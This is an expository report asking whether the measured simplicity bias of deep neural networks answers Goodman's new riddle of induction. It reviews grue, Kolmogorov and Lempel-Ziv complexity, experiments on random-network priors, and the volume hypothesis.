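# Does the simplicity bias of deep networks supply a non-arbitrary standard of projectibility?

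## Goodman's riddle and what a standard of projection must do

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when we infer that the next piece of copper will conduct electricity because every piece tested so far has. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that such reasoning has a gap that more evidence cannot close, because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many general statements that disagree about the next case. People readily extend some of these statements to new cases and would never think of extending others. Goodman called a statement, or a predicate in it, projectible if its past instances give reason to extend it to new cases. He called the problem of saying which ones are projectible the new riddle of induction. Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) reports that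 no solution has won wide acceptance and that many philosophers doubt there is one.

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, face the same gap, since they learn from a finite set of examples and must then handle new ones. Researchers have measured a tendency toward simple rules in these networks, even before they have learned anything. Nobody deliberately built in this simplicity bias, so some people see it as a standard of projectibility that does not depend on human taste. Others reply that it reflects a choice of language, or that it is a custom the networks inherited from their makers. To judge between these views, we need to know what the riddle is and what an answer to it must achieve.

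### Hume's habit

Goodman started from David Hume's observation that predictions neither report experience nor follow from it by logic. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume answered that "Custom or Habit" leads people from past cases to the next one. By this he meant a propensity to renew an act or operation that comes from repetition alone, without any reasoning. Someone who has always found heat with flame will expect heat on seeing a flame. Hume argued that reason cannot be responsible, because people draw a conclusion from a thousand similar instances that they would not draw from one, although the one differs in no respect from the others. People reasoning about circles would draw the same conclusion from one circle as from all of them, so repetition must add something other than reasoning. He counted the resulting belief among the natural instincts and did not claim to know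 why repetition has this effect.

Critics have long complained that this explains where our predictions come from but not whether we are entitled to make them. Goodman thought the complaint misguided. In his chapter *The New Riddle of Induction*, he argued that we justify a deductive inference by showing that it follows the rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept, revising each in light of the other. He held that induction needs no justification beyond this kind.

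Goodman did criticize Hume for imprecision, because some regularities form habits of expectation and others do not. Every word in a lecture so far has come before the final sentence, yet no listener concludes that every word will. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," Goodman wrote, so the theory that good predictions continue regularities from the past has very little content until we specify which regularities.

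### The emerald argument

Two of Goodman's examples show that people already distinguish generalizations that their instances support from those that they don't. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the other men there are. The two generalizations have the same grammatical form, so something else must explain the difference.

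Suppose a mineralogist has examined 1,000 emeralds before some date *t* and found each one green. Each seems to support "all emeralds are green". Goodman introduced a new predicate, "grue", which applies to things examined before *t* exactly when they are green, and to all other things exactly when they are blue. The 1,000 emeralds are therefore also grue, and if instances support a generalization, they support "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two generalizations conflict over any emerald first examined after *t*, which would be green if the first is true and blue if the second is.

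(The definition does not require any stone to change colour. If all emeralds are grue, the ones still in the ground are blue already, and the ones in the notebook stay green.)

The problem extends beyond emeralds. Let "emerose" apply to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, which by the same reasoning supports the prediction that roses examined after *t* will be blue. With a suitable predicate, this reasoning lets any evidence support any prediction. Speaks (2006), in the teaching notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, says that either the argument about green is as bad as the argument about grue, in which case induction fails too, or there is some relevant difference between the two.

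### Why the date is no defect

Most people's first thought is that "grue" cheats by mentioning a date. Goodman's reply uses a companion predicate, "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* just in case they are blue and to other things just in case they are green. The four possible cases then look like this:

| When someone examines the stone | In ordinary English | In the language of grue and bleen |
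|---|---|---|
| before *t* | green | grue |
| before *t* | blue | bleen |
| not before *t* | green | bleen |
| not before *t* | blue | grue |

An English speaker reads the table from left to right and needs a colour and a date to define "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words reads it from right to left and needs a date to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that the two languages match in all their semantic and syntactic properties, so whether a predicate involves a date depends on which words one takes as basic.

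Repairs to the date reply do little better. Ruling out any hypothesis that has an equivalent naming a particular time or place would exclude every hypothesis, since "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green". If we instead ruled out only hypotheses whose every equivalent names a time or place, none would be excluded, because a new word can always replace the reference. Mentioning a time is also not always a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, which cosmologists can use in perfectly good hypotheses.

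Speaks also lists a reply about properties rather than words, which is that whether a stone is grue depends on whether anyone has observed it, while whether it is green does not. This may well be the difference that matters, but a grue speaker will say that greenness is the property that varies with observation. To overrule her, we need some prior ground for treating green as the natural property, and finding that ground is the problem Goodman's riddle poses.

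### Why simplicity inherits the problem

According to *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019), the answer that learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning, gives to Goodman is to apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest explanation that fits. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recounts Goodman's rejoinder that "simple" and "complicated" themselves depend on our language.

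The standard mathematical measure of simplicity makes the dependence easy to see. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) includes in the definition the words "in a given programming language". Written out,

K_L(x) = the length of the shortest program in language L whose output is x.

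Suppose there are 2,000 emeralds and the first 1,000 are examined before *t*. In a language with symbols for green and blue, "write green 2,000 times" produces the ordinary forecast, while the grue forecast needs the longer "write green 1,000 times, then blue 1,000 times". If the language instead has symbols for grue and bleen, the ordinary forecast becomes "write grue 1,000 times, then bleen 1,000 times", and the grue forecast is the shorter "write grue 2,000 times". Which forecast has the shorter description therefore depends on the language. A theorem limits how much description lengths can differ between any two general-purpose languages, but *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that for one particular sequence the gap between two choices of language can be of any size.

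The problem extends beyond invented colour words. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another; the unit circle, for instance, is *r* = 1 in polar coordinates and *x*² + *y*² = 1 in Cartesian coordinates. In an extreme case that Scorzato describes, one can bundle all the hypotheses of any theory, however complicated, into a new symbol Ξ and write the theory as a single hypothesis, Ξ = 0.

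Scorzato thinks he can block the trick by requiring a theory to also list quantities that scientists can measure directly. A direct measurement, in his sense, gives a central value with an unbroken range of error around it. Ξ generally fails this condition, and he argues that grue also fails it when the measurement falls at the changeover date. He then defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, in any language, that meets the condition. If the proposal holds up, simplicity no longer depends on vocabulary, though much rests on what counts as a direct measurement.

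### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed curve called the activation function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer. The weights change while the architecture stays fixed, which includes the number of layers, how they connect, and which activation function the units use. A large network has billions of weights.

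Training sets the weights. The engineers begin with random values, feed in examples with known answers, and compute how far off the outputs are. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The engineers don't specify a rule for the network to follow, and it ends up computing some function that fits the examples.

Suppose a small network is trained on the mineralogist's 1,000 records to take the date of an examination as input and output the colour of the emerald. A function that gives "green" for every date has zero error on these records, and so does one that gives "green" up to *t* and "blue" from then on. Gradient descent works only to reduce this error, which is the same for both functions. The trained network's output for a date after *t* therefore comes from its inductive bias, meaning anything that makes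 a learner settle on one rule over others that fit its data equally well. The architecture contributes to this bias, and the random starting weights and the details of the training procedure can too. The input coding, which is the rule for turning dates into numbers, also matters.

Real networks project predicates that people would not. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's problem to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that lead a network to a wrong answer. Researchers trace this vulnerability to features they call "non-robust", which the paper describes as "incomprehensible to humans". A network can classify by these features even though English has no word for them.

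### Three tests for a non-arbitrary standard

A standard of projection selects which of the generalizations that fit the evidence to extend to new cases. English vocabulary does that, and so would a grue speaker's vocabulary. Calling a standard non-arbitrary adds a claim with three parts, some of which can be true while others are false.

The invariance test comes from the table of emeralds. If two people describe the same facts in different words, or code them in different numbers, the standard should give the same result for both. Counting the words in a hypothesis fails this test because the count favours green in one language and grue in the other.

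A standard fails the independence test if the people it is meant to guide put it there themselves. Someone who picks a language with "green" as a basic word, and then finds that the green hypothesis is shorter, has only recovered their own preference. Goodman made much the same point about attempts to separate purely qualitative predicates from the rest. He wrote that he could tell which were which only by asking whether they were well behaved, which was the question at issue. People can also put a standard in without meaning to, since a device can carry its makers' preferences without their noticing. Goodman would not have accepted this test, because on his own solution, entrenchment, a predicate becomes projectible through people's past use of it.

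The last test is reliability, meaning there should be some reason to expect that the standard projects correctly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* separates defining and measuring simplicity from justifying a preference for it, and quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who thought Occam's razor useful in physics but dangerous in biology. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the argument that a simplicity preference helps only where it matches the domain, so the preference amounts to an assumption that the domain is simple, and any defence of it is circular. The paper holds that a more modest justification, relative to a chosen model, is still possible.

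A strict follower of Goodman would drop the requirement that a standard give us reason to expect its predictions to succeed. Goodman said that anyone who wants to know beforehand which predictions will come true is asking for prevision, and Scorzato objects that demanding likely future success brings back Hume's problem, which nobody expects to solve. This report keeps the requirement in a weak form. It asks for a reason, not a guarantee, and the argument may draw on the ordinary inductions that everyone already relies on. Without the requirement, drawing one of the rival predictions out of a hat could qualify as a standard, because it gives the same result in any language and serves nobody's preferences, yet no one should plan around it. A good track record isn't enough either, because up to *t* the grue forecaster's record is exactly as good as the green forecaster's.

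### A moral counterpart of grue

Moral rules also go beyond the cases that people have judged. Makin (2012), in a philosophy dissertation at the University of Pittsburgh, describes a common method in ethics, in which philosophers float general rules as potential principles and come to regard them as confirmed. If moral principles get support in anything like the way that hypotheses do, the riddle applies to them. Consider two moral generalizations:

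- Cruelty is wrong.
- Cruelty is wrong if examined before 2030, permitted afterwards.

Every act of cruelty judged so far fits both. They differ on acts first judged in 2030 or later.

Dates can matter morally, since keeping borrowed money is permitted before it falls due and wrong afterwards, so the mention of a date does not by itself explain why the dated rule looks absurd. The symmetry carries over as well. A speaker could have one basic word for acts that are either examined before 2030 and wrong or not so examined and permitted, and a second word for the reverse. In her language, "cruelty is wrong" would need the date. Almost everyone is sure that she would be mistaken to extend her rule past 2029. The riddle is what makes her mistaken, apart from our being used to the other rule.

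The moral case is harder than the emerald case in two ways. First, the evidence consists of verdicts, which can be wrong. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* describes hypothetical hiring software that learns from twenty years of résumés from a workplace that was biased against women throughout that time. A rule could fit that record perfectly and, by continuing it faithfully, continue the bias. Second, the reliability test is harder to apply. After *t*, someone can dig up an emerald and settle which rule projected correctly by looking at its colour. In 2030 people will judge new acts of cruelty, but philosophers dispute whether those judgements can settle which moral rule projected correctly.

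## How the simplicity bias of neural networks is measured

Researchers can study the inductive bias a network has before training by recording what it computes when its weights are random. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a problem small enough to describe completely, and later work has built on their method.

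### Sampling random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a network that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives one output, also 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible input strings, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network has two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 40 units each, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers in total. The researchers checked that it can express almost all of the functions, so any unevenness in the results does not come from an inability to compute the rest.

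The method has four steps:

1. Draw every weight at random from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve.
2. Feed the network all 128 strings and write down its 128 answers. This list is the function *f*.
3. Repeat with fresh weights, millions or billions of times.
4. Estimate P(*f*), the probability that a random network computes *f*, as the share of draws that produced it.

P(*f*) is the prior over functions. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39, and a hundred million draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the probability fell in inverse proportion to the rank *r*:

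P(*r*) = 1 / (*r* × ln 2^128)

According to this formula, the most common function appears in about one network in 89, and the tenth most common in about one in 890. The formula fits the curve closely without any adjustable parameters. The researchers also tried several distributions for the weights, and the choice made little difference.

They put the full range of probabilities at 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation. Their largest sample had 10^10 networks, too few to directly measure the probability of functions rarer than one in 10^10. A smaller sampling problem is that a function that appears once in 10^8 draws gets an estimate of 10^−8 even if its true probability is far lower. They left such functions out of their plots of probability against complexity.

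Researchers can find that random networks compute some functions far more often than others by counting, without deciding which functions are simple. To call this pattern a simplicity bias, they must also score the functions for complexity.

### Scoring a function

Kolmogorov complexity would be the obvious score, but no program can compute it for every string. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used a stand-in called Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. The procedure reads the list of 128 answers from left to right and cuts it into chunks, ending each chunk as soon as it forms a pattern that has not occurred earlier in the list. Repetitive lists give a few long chunks, while irregular lists give many short ones. If *N* is the number of chunks, the score is

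K(*f*) = log₂(128) × (*N* reading forwards + *N* reading backwards) / 2,

where log₂(128) is 7. A list of 128 identical answers gets a score of 7 by definition.

The emerald forecasts can serve as an example. Number 128 days from 0 to 127, write each number as a seven-digit binary string, and let 1 mean green and 0 mean blue. The green forecast is a list of 128 ones and scores 7. The grue forecast with a changeover on day 64 is 64 ones followed by 64 zeros, which makes three chunks in either direction and scores 21. (If 1 means grue and 0 means bleen, the two scores trade places, as the program lengths did.)

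When Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted probability against this score, all the high-probability functions had low scores. The pattern follows an upper limit that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a much wider class of input-output maps:

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on the function. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a function with a complexity score of 20 turns up in at most about one network in a million, and a function with a score of 40 in at most about one in a trillion.

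The limit holds, roughly, because the procedure that turns weights into a function is easy to describe. It puts the weights into the architecture and evaluates the network on every string. Any complexity in the function must therefore come from the weights. A complicated function needs much of the information in the weights to be just right, which rarely happens when they are drawn at random, while a simple function needs much less. The argument also requires that there be many more weight settings than functions, and that the map from weights to functions be nonlinear and not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs. It shows only what form the bias takes if there is one, so the researchers needed the sampling to test whether a given map is biased.

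Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar overall results when they replaced Lempel-Ziv with four other measures, including the number of operations in a compact logical expression for the function and two measures of how often the answer changes when the input changes slightly. The measures differed on particular functions, and the researchers call it an open question which one best captures regularity in the real world.

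They also studied a case closer to ordinary practice, in which four-layer networks with random weights sorted 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, into two classes. Nobody can list all the functions on photographs, so they scored each sorting by the share of images whose label changes after a small change to the image. Here too the probable sortings had low scores. This is weaker evidence than the seven-input result, because the probabilities come from a mathematical approximation and the score covers only one aspect of complexity.

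### Weakening the bias on purpose

A correlation between random networks and simple functions does not show whether the bias affects training. Some other property of networks might explain their success on new cases. Testing this requires changing the bias and observing the effect. But in networks with the common activation function ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, drawing the weights differently barely changes the bias.

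In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues got round this by using a different activation function, tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a bell curve and varied its spread, σ. When σ is around 1, a tanh network behaves much like a ReLU network. When σ is large, small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated answers, which physicists call the chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues show that with infinite depth and infinite σ, every function becomes equally likely and the simplicity bias disappears. The bias therefore depends on design choices, and a neural network can lack it, although engineers do not normally use such settings.

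The experiment used the same seven-input problem with networks of ten layers, 40 units wide. The researchers estimated the prior for values of the spread σ from 1 to 8, using 10^8 random draws for each, and the bias weakened as σ rose. Then they trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8. For each run, they picked a target function and trained the network on the correct answers for 64 of the 128 strings, chosen at random, until it made no errors on them. Then they counted its errors on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starting points for each target, and the targets ranged from very simple to very complex.

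For comparison they used an unbiased learner, which picks at random from all the functions that fit the 64 training answers. There are 2^64 of these, about 2 × 10^19, and among them each unseen string gets a 0 as often as a 1, so, as in Goodman's problem, the observed cases fit conflicting predictions equally well. The unbiased learner is therefore right about half the time on new strings.

The σ = 1 networks did much better than the σ = 8 networks on simple targets. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex ones. The σ = 1 networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks usually learned more complex ones. In a related test with 100 training strings, no σ = 1 network ended with a complexity score much above 70, and no σ = 8 network ended much below it, although both kinds had fitted the same answers.

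A version of the experiment on images gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Test errors increased when they made the weights more spread out or added layers, both of which push a network toward chaos. When they replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target function more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

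### How strong the bias has to be

The σ = 8 networks still have a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times more likely in them than the average function. But these networks do badly on simple targets because of how many functions there are at each level of complexity.

Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, because there are far more long descriptions than short ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. To find the probability that a random network computes *some* function of complexity K, written P(K), we multiply the number of such functions by the probability of each:

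P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−K) = 1 (times a constant)

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. For example, there are about a million functions with K = 20, each with a relative probability of about one in a million, and about 10^30 functions with K = 100, each with a relative probability of about one in 10^30.

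If the bias is slightly weaker, so that each function's probability falls as 2^(−0.9K), the factors no longer cancel and P(K) grows as 2^(0.1K). Functions with K = 100 are then 2^8 = 256 times more likely as a group than those with K = 20. Weakening the preference for simple functions by only a tenth is enough to make most random networks compute complicated functions.

The measurements match this account. P(K) was nearly flat for σ = 1 and rose exponentially with K for σ = 8. The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) described the bias as strong enough to counteract the growth in the number of functions. The published abstract states that it "exactly counteracts" this growth. The earlier wording seems safer, since the measured curve is only nearly flat.

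They also set a maximum complexity and discarded any learned function above it. The unbiased learner's error rose steadily as they raised the maximum, because it had more wrong functions to choose from. The error of the σ = 1 networks hardly changed once the maximum exceeded the target's complexity, because these networks rarely learn very complex functions anyway.

### From random networks to trained ones

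The measurements of the prior describe networks with random weights, so they matter for projection only if they predict what a network does after training. There is a standard way to derive such a prediction.

Imagine drawing random networks and discarding each one that gets any training answer wrong. The functions that the surviving networks compute follow what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior. If S is the set of training examples, then for any function that fits them all

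P(*f* | S) = P(*f*) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. A function that makes any error on S gets zero. Now take two functions that both fit, such as the green forecast and the grue forecast. Dividing one posterior by the other removes P(S), which leaves

P(green | S) / P(grue | S) = P(green) / P(grue).

Among random networks, the odds of green over grue are the same before and after discarding those that don't fit the observed emeralds. On this account, any preference for green over grue comes entirely from the prior over functions, and not from the evidence, which Goodman said could not supply it.

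In practice, training usually relies on stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, rather than on discarding networks until one fits. Whether the two procedures arrive at the same functions is an empirical question.

Valle Pérez and colleagues made a first comparison on the seven-input problem. They gave networks 118 of the 128 answers, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 functions that fit, and compared how often training found each function with that function's posterior probability. The two agreed closely, with some scatter. One weakness is that plain stochastic gradient descent could not learn the training answers perfectly, so the researchers used two variants of it. Another is that they approximated the posterior with a method that requires a value for the spread of the weights, and a smaller value made the agreement considerably worse.

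Mingard and colleagues also tested the idea by predicting how complex the functions found by training would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of the strings fits *m* random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^*m*. For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of the strings has about one chance in 850 of fitting 64 examples. For each level of complexity, the researchers averaged this probability over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied the average by the measured P(K). The prediction uses only untrained networks and facts about the target function.

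They then trained 1,000 networks from different starting points and compared the actual distribution of complexity with the predicted one. The two were close for σ = 1 and σ = 8, across three targets and several training set sizes. Using one function or 50 instead of five changed little. The prior accounts for most of the difference between the two σ values without any reference to training. This matters because changing σ might also affect how training proceeds, which could have explained the difference instead.

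For larger networks, Mingard and colleagues rely on a 2021 study by some of the same researchers, which compared gradient descent with random sampling on images and film reviews, using several architectures. It found that, to a first approximation, the two methods reach each function with the same probability. Mingard and colleagues grant that training may add useful biases of its own, and that these probably matter in large systems such as GPT-4.

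### Where gradient descent and random sampling part

Other researchers tested this claim, known as the volume hypothesis, more directly and got conflicting results. The hypothesis is that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up most of the space, so almost any method of finding a fit would find a good one. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted its training data, and these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a simulation method from physics, and in many of their models the typical network that fitted the training data did at least as well on new data as trained networks.

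Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 examples, because larger sets require too many guesses, while Yang and colleagues used far more. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed this difference and, in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images.

With 600 images, drawing weights at random would take far too long, so the researchers used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy. The algorithm moves through the possible weight settings, keeping a running estimate of how many have each combination of training and test accuracy, and becomes less likely to return to combinations it has already visited often. Eventually it gives the relative number of settings even for combinations too rare to find by random drawing. From these numbers the researchers obtained the typical test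 accuracy of a network that fits all its training images, and compared it with the accuracy that gradient descent reached with the same architecture. Every weight could only be +1 or −1, and the largest run took 645 hours.

The networks sorted images into ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of pictures of clothes. The basic network, which has about 76,000 weights, had the following test accuracies.

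| Images | Training examples | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap generally shrinks as the data grow, which would explain why the two earlier groups disagreed. But for a deeper network on the digits, it went back up from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. At 600 examples, gradient descent was still ahead by at least 5 points for every network and dataset, and the experiment did not include sizes at which the gap might close.

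A randomly sampled network that fits 30 images already does much better than guessing, so the architecture contributes to accuracy. But gradient descent roughly doubles that accuracy when data are scarce, which is when inductive bias matters most. A trained network's inductive bias consists of the prior plus whatever training adds. Random sampling measures only the prior, which limits what we can infer from it about trained networks. Pakman and colleagues measured accuracy rather than complexity, so their results don't show whether the part that training adds also favors simple functions.

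They also object to the 2021 study because it relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers, that real networks do not meet. Their own networks are unusual too, since practical networks rarely restrict weights to two values. The match in the seven-input experiments may be good partly because those networks saw 64 of the 128 possible strings, whereas 30 images are a tiny fraction of all possible images.

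### What the complexity score can miss

Lempel-Ziv complexity is computed on an ordered list, so a function's score depends on the order in which its input strings are listed. The seven-input experiments list them in numerical order, from 0000000 to 1111111. The function a network computes doesn't depend on this order, and neither does P(*f*). Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that a much more complicated order would change the scores and produce a very different P(K).

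They reply that a complicated order would not reflect the function's true complexity, because specifying the order takes extra bits. There are 128! ways to order the strings, so picking out an arbitrary one takes about 716 bits, more than five times the length of the list of answers. However, this calculation assumes that numerical order takes no bits to specify, which holds for people who count in the usual way. The reply works against an order invented as a counterexample, but against a speaker who has always used another order, it faces the same difficulty as the objection that "grue" mentions a date.

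Even with the inputs in the usual order, Lempel-Ziv complexity only approximates Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can print the digits of π, but they get a high Lempel-Ziv score because the procedure finds no repeated patterns in them. A simple function can also be very rare, because the formula P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*) sets only an upper limit on its probability. On a smaller problem with five inputs, Mingard and colleagues found that the function whose 32 answers are 1001 repeated eight times never came up in 10^8 random networks, although its score is low.

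This function is easy to describe in words. It outputs 1 when the last two inputs are the same and 0 when they differ. It depends on only two of the five inputs, and it is the negation of parity on those two.

The parity function outputs whether the number of ones in a string is odd. A very short program can compute it by going through the string and flipping the answer at every 1. The same program works for seven inputs or seven million, so parity has very low Kolmogorov complexity in any ordinary programming language. If networks were biased towards functions just because they have short programs, they should be strongly biased towards parity.

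Mingard and colleagues included parity among the targets for the five-input problem because researchers generally consider it hard for networks to learn. They report that a trained network's answers on unseen strings can be worse than random guessing on parity. They explain this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method performs equally well on average across all possible targets. A network that beats chance on simple targets must therefore fall below chance on some others, including parity.

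A network can do worse than chance on parity because changing any one input changes the answer. Each string therefore has the opposite answer to all of its nearest neighbours, and a learner that predicts similar answers for similar strings will be systematically wrong. This explanation fits the measurements, which show that random networks are more likely to compute functions whose answers seldom change when one input changes.

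Parity's complexity differs greatly from one measure to another. On seven inputs its Lempel-Ziv score is about 91, roughly half of 179, the highest score in a hundred million random lists. The measures that count how many strings have a neighbour with a different answer give parity the maximum score, since every string has such a neighbour. So does the logical-expression score, which writes functions with "and", "or" and "not" in a fixed format. Parity needs 64 clauses in that format, as many as any function of seven inputs can need. If a symbol for "exactly one of these two" is added, parity takes six operations.

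The term "simplicity bias" accurately describes how neural networks behave under the scores that researchers used. Those scores agree with one another on most functions but not on parity, where the networks' behaviour fits the scores that count changes between neighbouring inputs better than it fits the length of the shortest program.

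## The view that the bias is a standard nobody chose

Despite exceptions such as parity, the preference of random networks for simple functions is enough to build an answer to Goodman. Its strongest version has four premises:

1. Nobody designed the bias. It comes from the map from weights to functions, since far more weight settings compute simple functions than complicated ones.
2. The bias recurs in networks that differ in architecture, size and task.
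3. The functions that networks favour are roughly those with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is nearly the same in every general-purpose language.
4. Learners with this bias do well on real problems.

The conclusion is that something other than our vocabulary favours green over grue.

The view is appealing because, if an English speaker and a grue speaker train the same network on the same file of numbers, the network gives both of them the same forecast for the day after *t*. Each line of the file gives the date of an examination and a code for the colour, and the network has no words for colours. If the forecast is green, the grue speaker cannot attribute that to English. She can still object to the codes in the file, so the argument needs the premise about Kolmogorov complexity to show that the choice of symbols hardly matters.

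The preference could be strong. On the seven-input problem, the green forecast scored 7 and the grue forecast 21. If probability falls as 2^(−K), a random network computes the green forecast 2^14, or about 16,000, times as often as the grue one. Discarding the networks that do not fit the emeralds examined so far does not change this ratio.

Machine-learning researchers assert different combinations of the premises. Mingard and colleagues trace the bias to the architecture and report that probability falls roughly as 2^(−K). Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that very different networks have the same bias and that real data match it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that much simpler learners can have it too.

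The conclusion about green and grue goes beyond what these papers claim. Goldblum and colleagues open with Hume's problem of induction but do not mention Goodman. Mingard and colleagues come closest when they suggest that, given the success of networks in science, the networks' biases must reflect "something deep about the structure of the natural world". This would explain why the bias works, but it leaves open whether the bias can settle which predicates are projectible.

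### Why simple functions get more of the weight settings

The argument for the first premise comes from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program lengths. The easiest case to follow is a computer that runs random programs.

Suppose a general-purpose computer receives 1,000 random bits, and some function has a 20-bit program. If the computer stops reading after those 20 bits, the other 980 can take any values, so 2^980 of the 2^1000 possible inputs, or about one in a million, produce this function. If another function's shortest program has 900 bits, only about 2^100 inputs produce it. The simpler function is far more likely because its program leaves more of the bits free. According to the coding theorem, the total probability of a function, summed over all its programs, is 2^(−K) up to a constant factor, where K is the length of its shortest program.

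A network is not a general-purpose computer, but half of the theorem carries over to it. The argument has five steps:

1. Write a program that describes the network's architecture and how to draw its weights.
2. Have the program go through every possible weight setting and work out which function each one computes. (There are finitely many settings, because computers store numbers to a limited precision.) This gives P(*f*) for every function.
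3. Have the program assign each function a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. A standard method gives a function with probability P(*f*) a codeword of about log₂(1/P(*f*)) bits, so a function that one random network in 1,024 computes gets 10 bits.
4. The program and the codeword together pick out *f*. If the program has *c* bits, *f* has a description of about log₂(1/P(*f*)) + *c* bits.
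5. K(*f*) is the length of the shortest description, so it cannot be larger than this. Rearranging gives P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−K(*f*) + *c*).

Step 2 would take a very long time to run, but that doesn't affect Kolmogorov complexity, which depends only on a program's length. The upper bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived has the same form, but with a computable measure of complexity in place of K and with adjustable constants.

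The argument doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which functions are simple. It only requires a network that is much easier to describe than most of the functions it can compute. Image networks easily meet this condition. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art one that can be written in 280 characters of code, given the usual software library, whereas an arbitrary labelling of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 takes about 166,000 bits to specify.

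In the seven-input problem, no function needs much more than 128 bits, but a program that describes the network probably takes several hundred, so *c* exceeds K and the limit excludes nothing. The sampled probabilities still follow a limit of this form, with smaller constants, so the theorem suggests this pattern but does not prove it.

The half of the theorem that guarantees every simple function is common does not carry over, which is why 1001 repeated eight times could be missing.

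### Real data and the networks that fit them

Goldblum and colleagues answer the "no free lunch" theorems by arguing that real problems are very different from a random draw from all possible targets, because real data can be compressed.

There are few short programs, so at most a fraction 2^(1−*k*) of all files of a given length can be shortened by *k* bits. For example, at most about one random file in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and a collection of speech recordings, LibriSpeech, to 8.36 gigabytes, counting the decompression program in each total. If the files were random, the chance of compressing the reviews this far would be below 10^(−1,292,913,987), and the chance for the recordings would be smaller still. When the researchers shuffled the contents, the same method compressed the files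 only to 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the data.

These numbers rule out only the hypothesis that the data are pure noise. A record of 1,000 green emeralds followed by 1,000 blue ones also compresses to almost nothing, so the compressibility of real data gives no reason to prefer green to grue.

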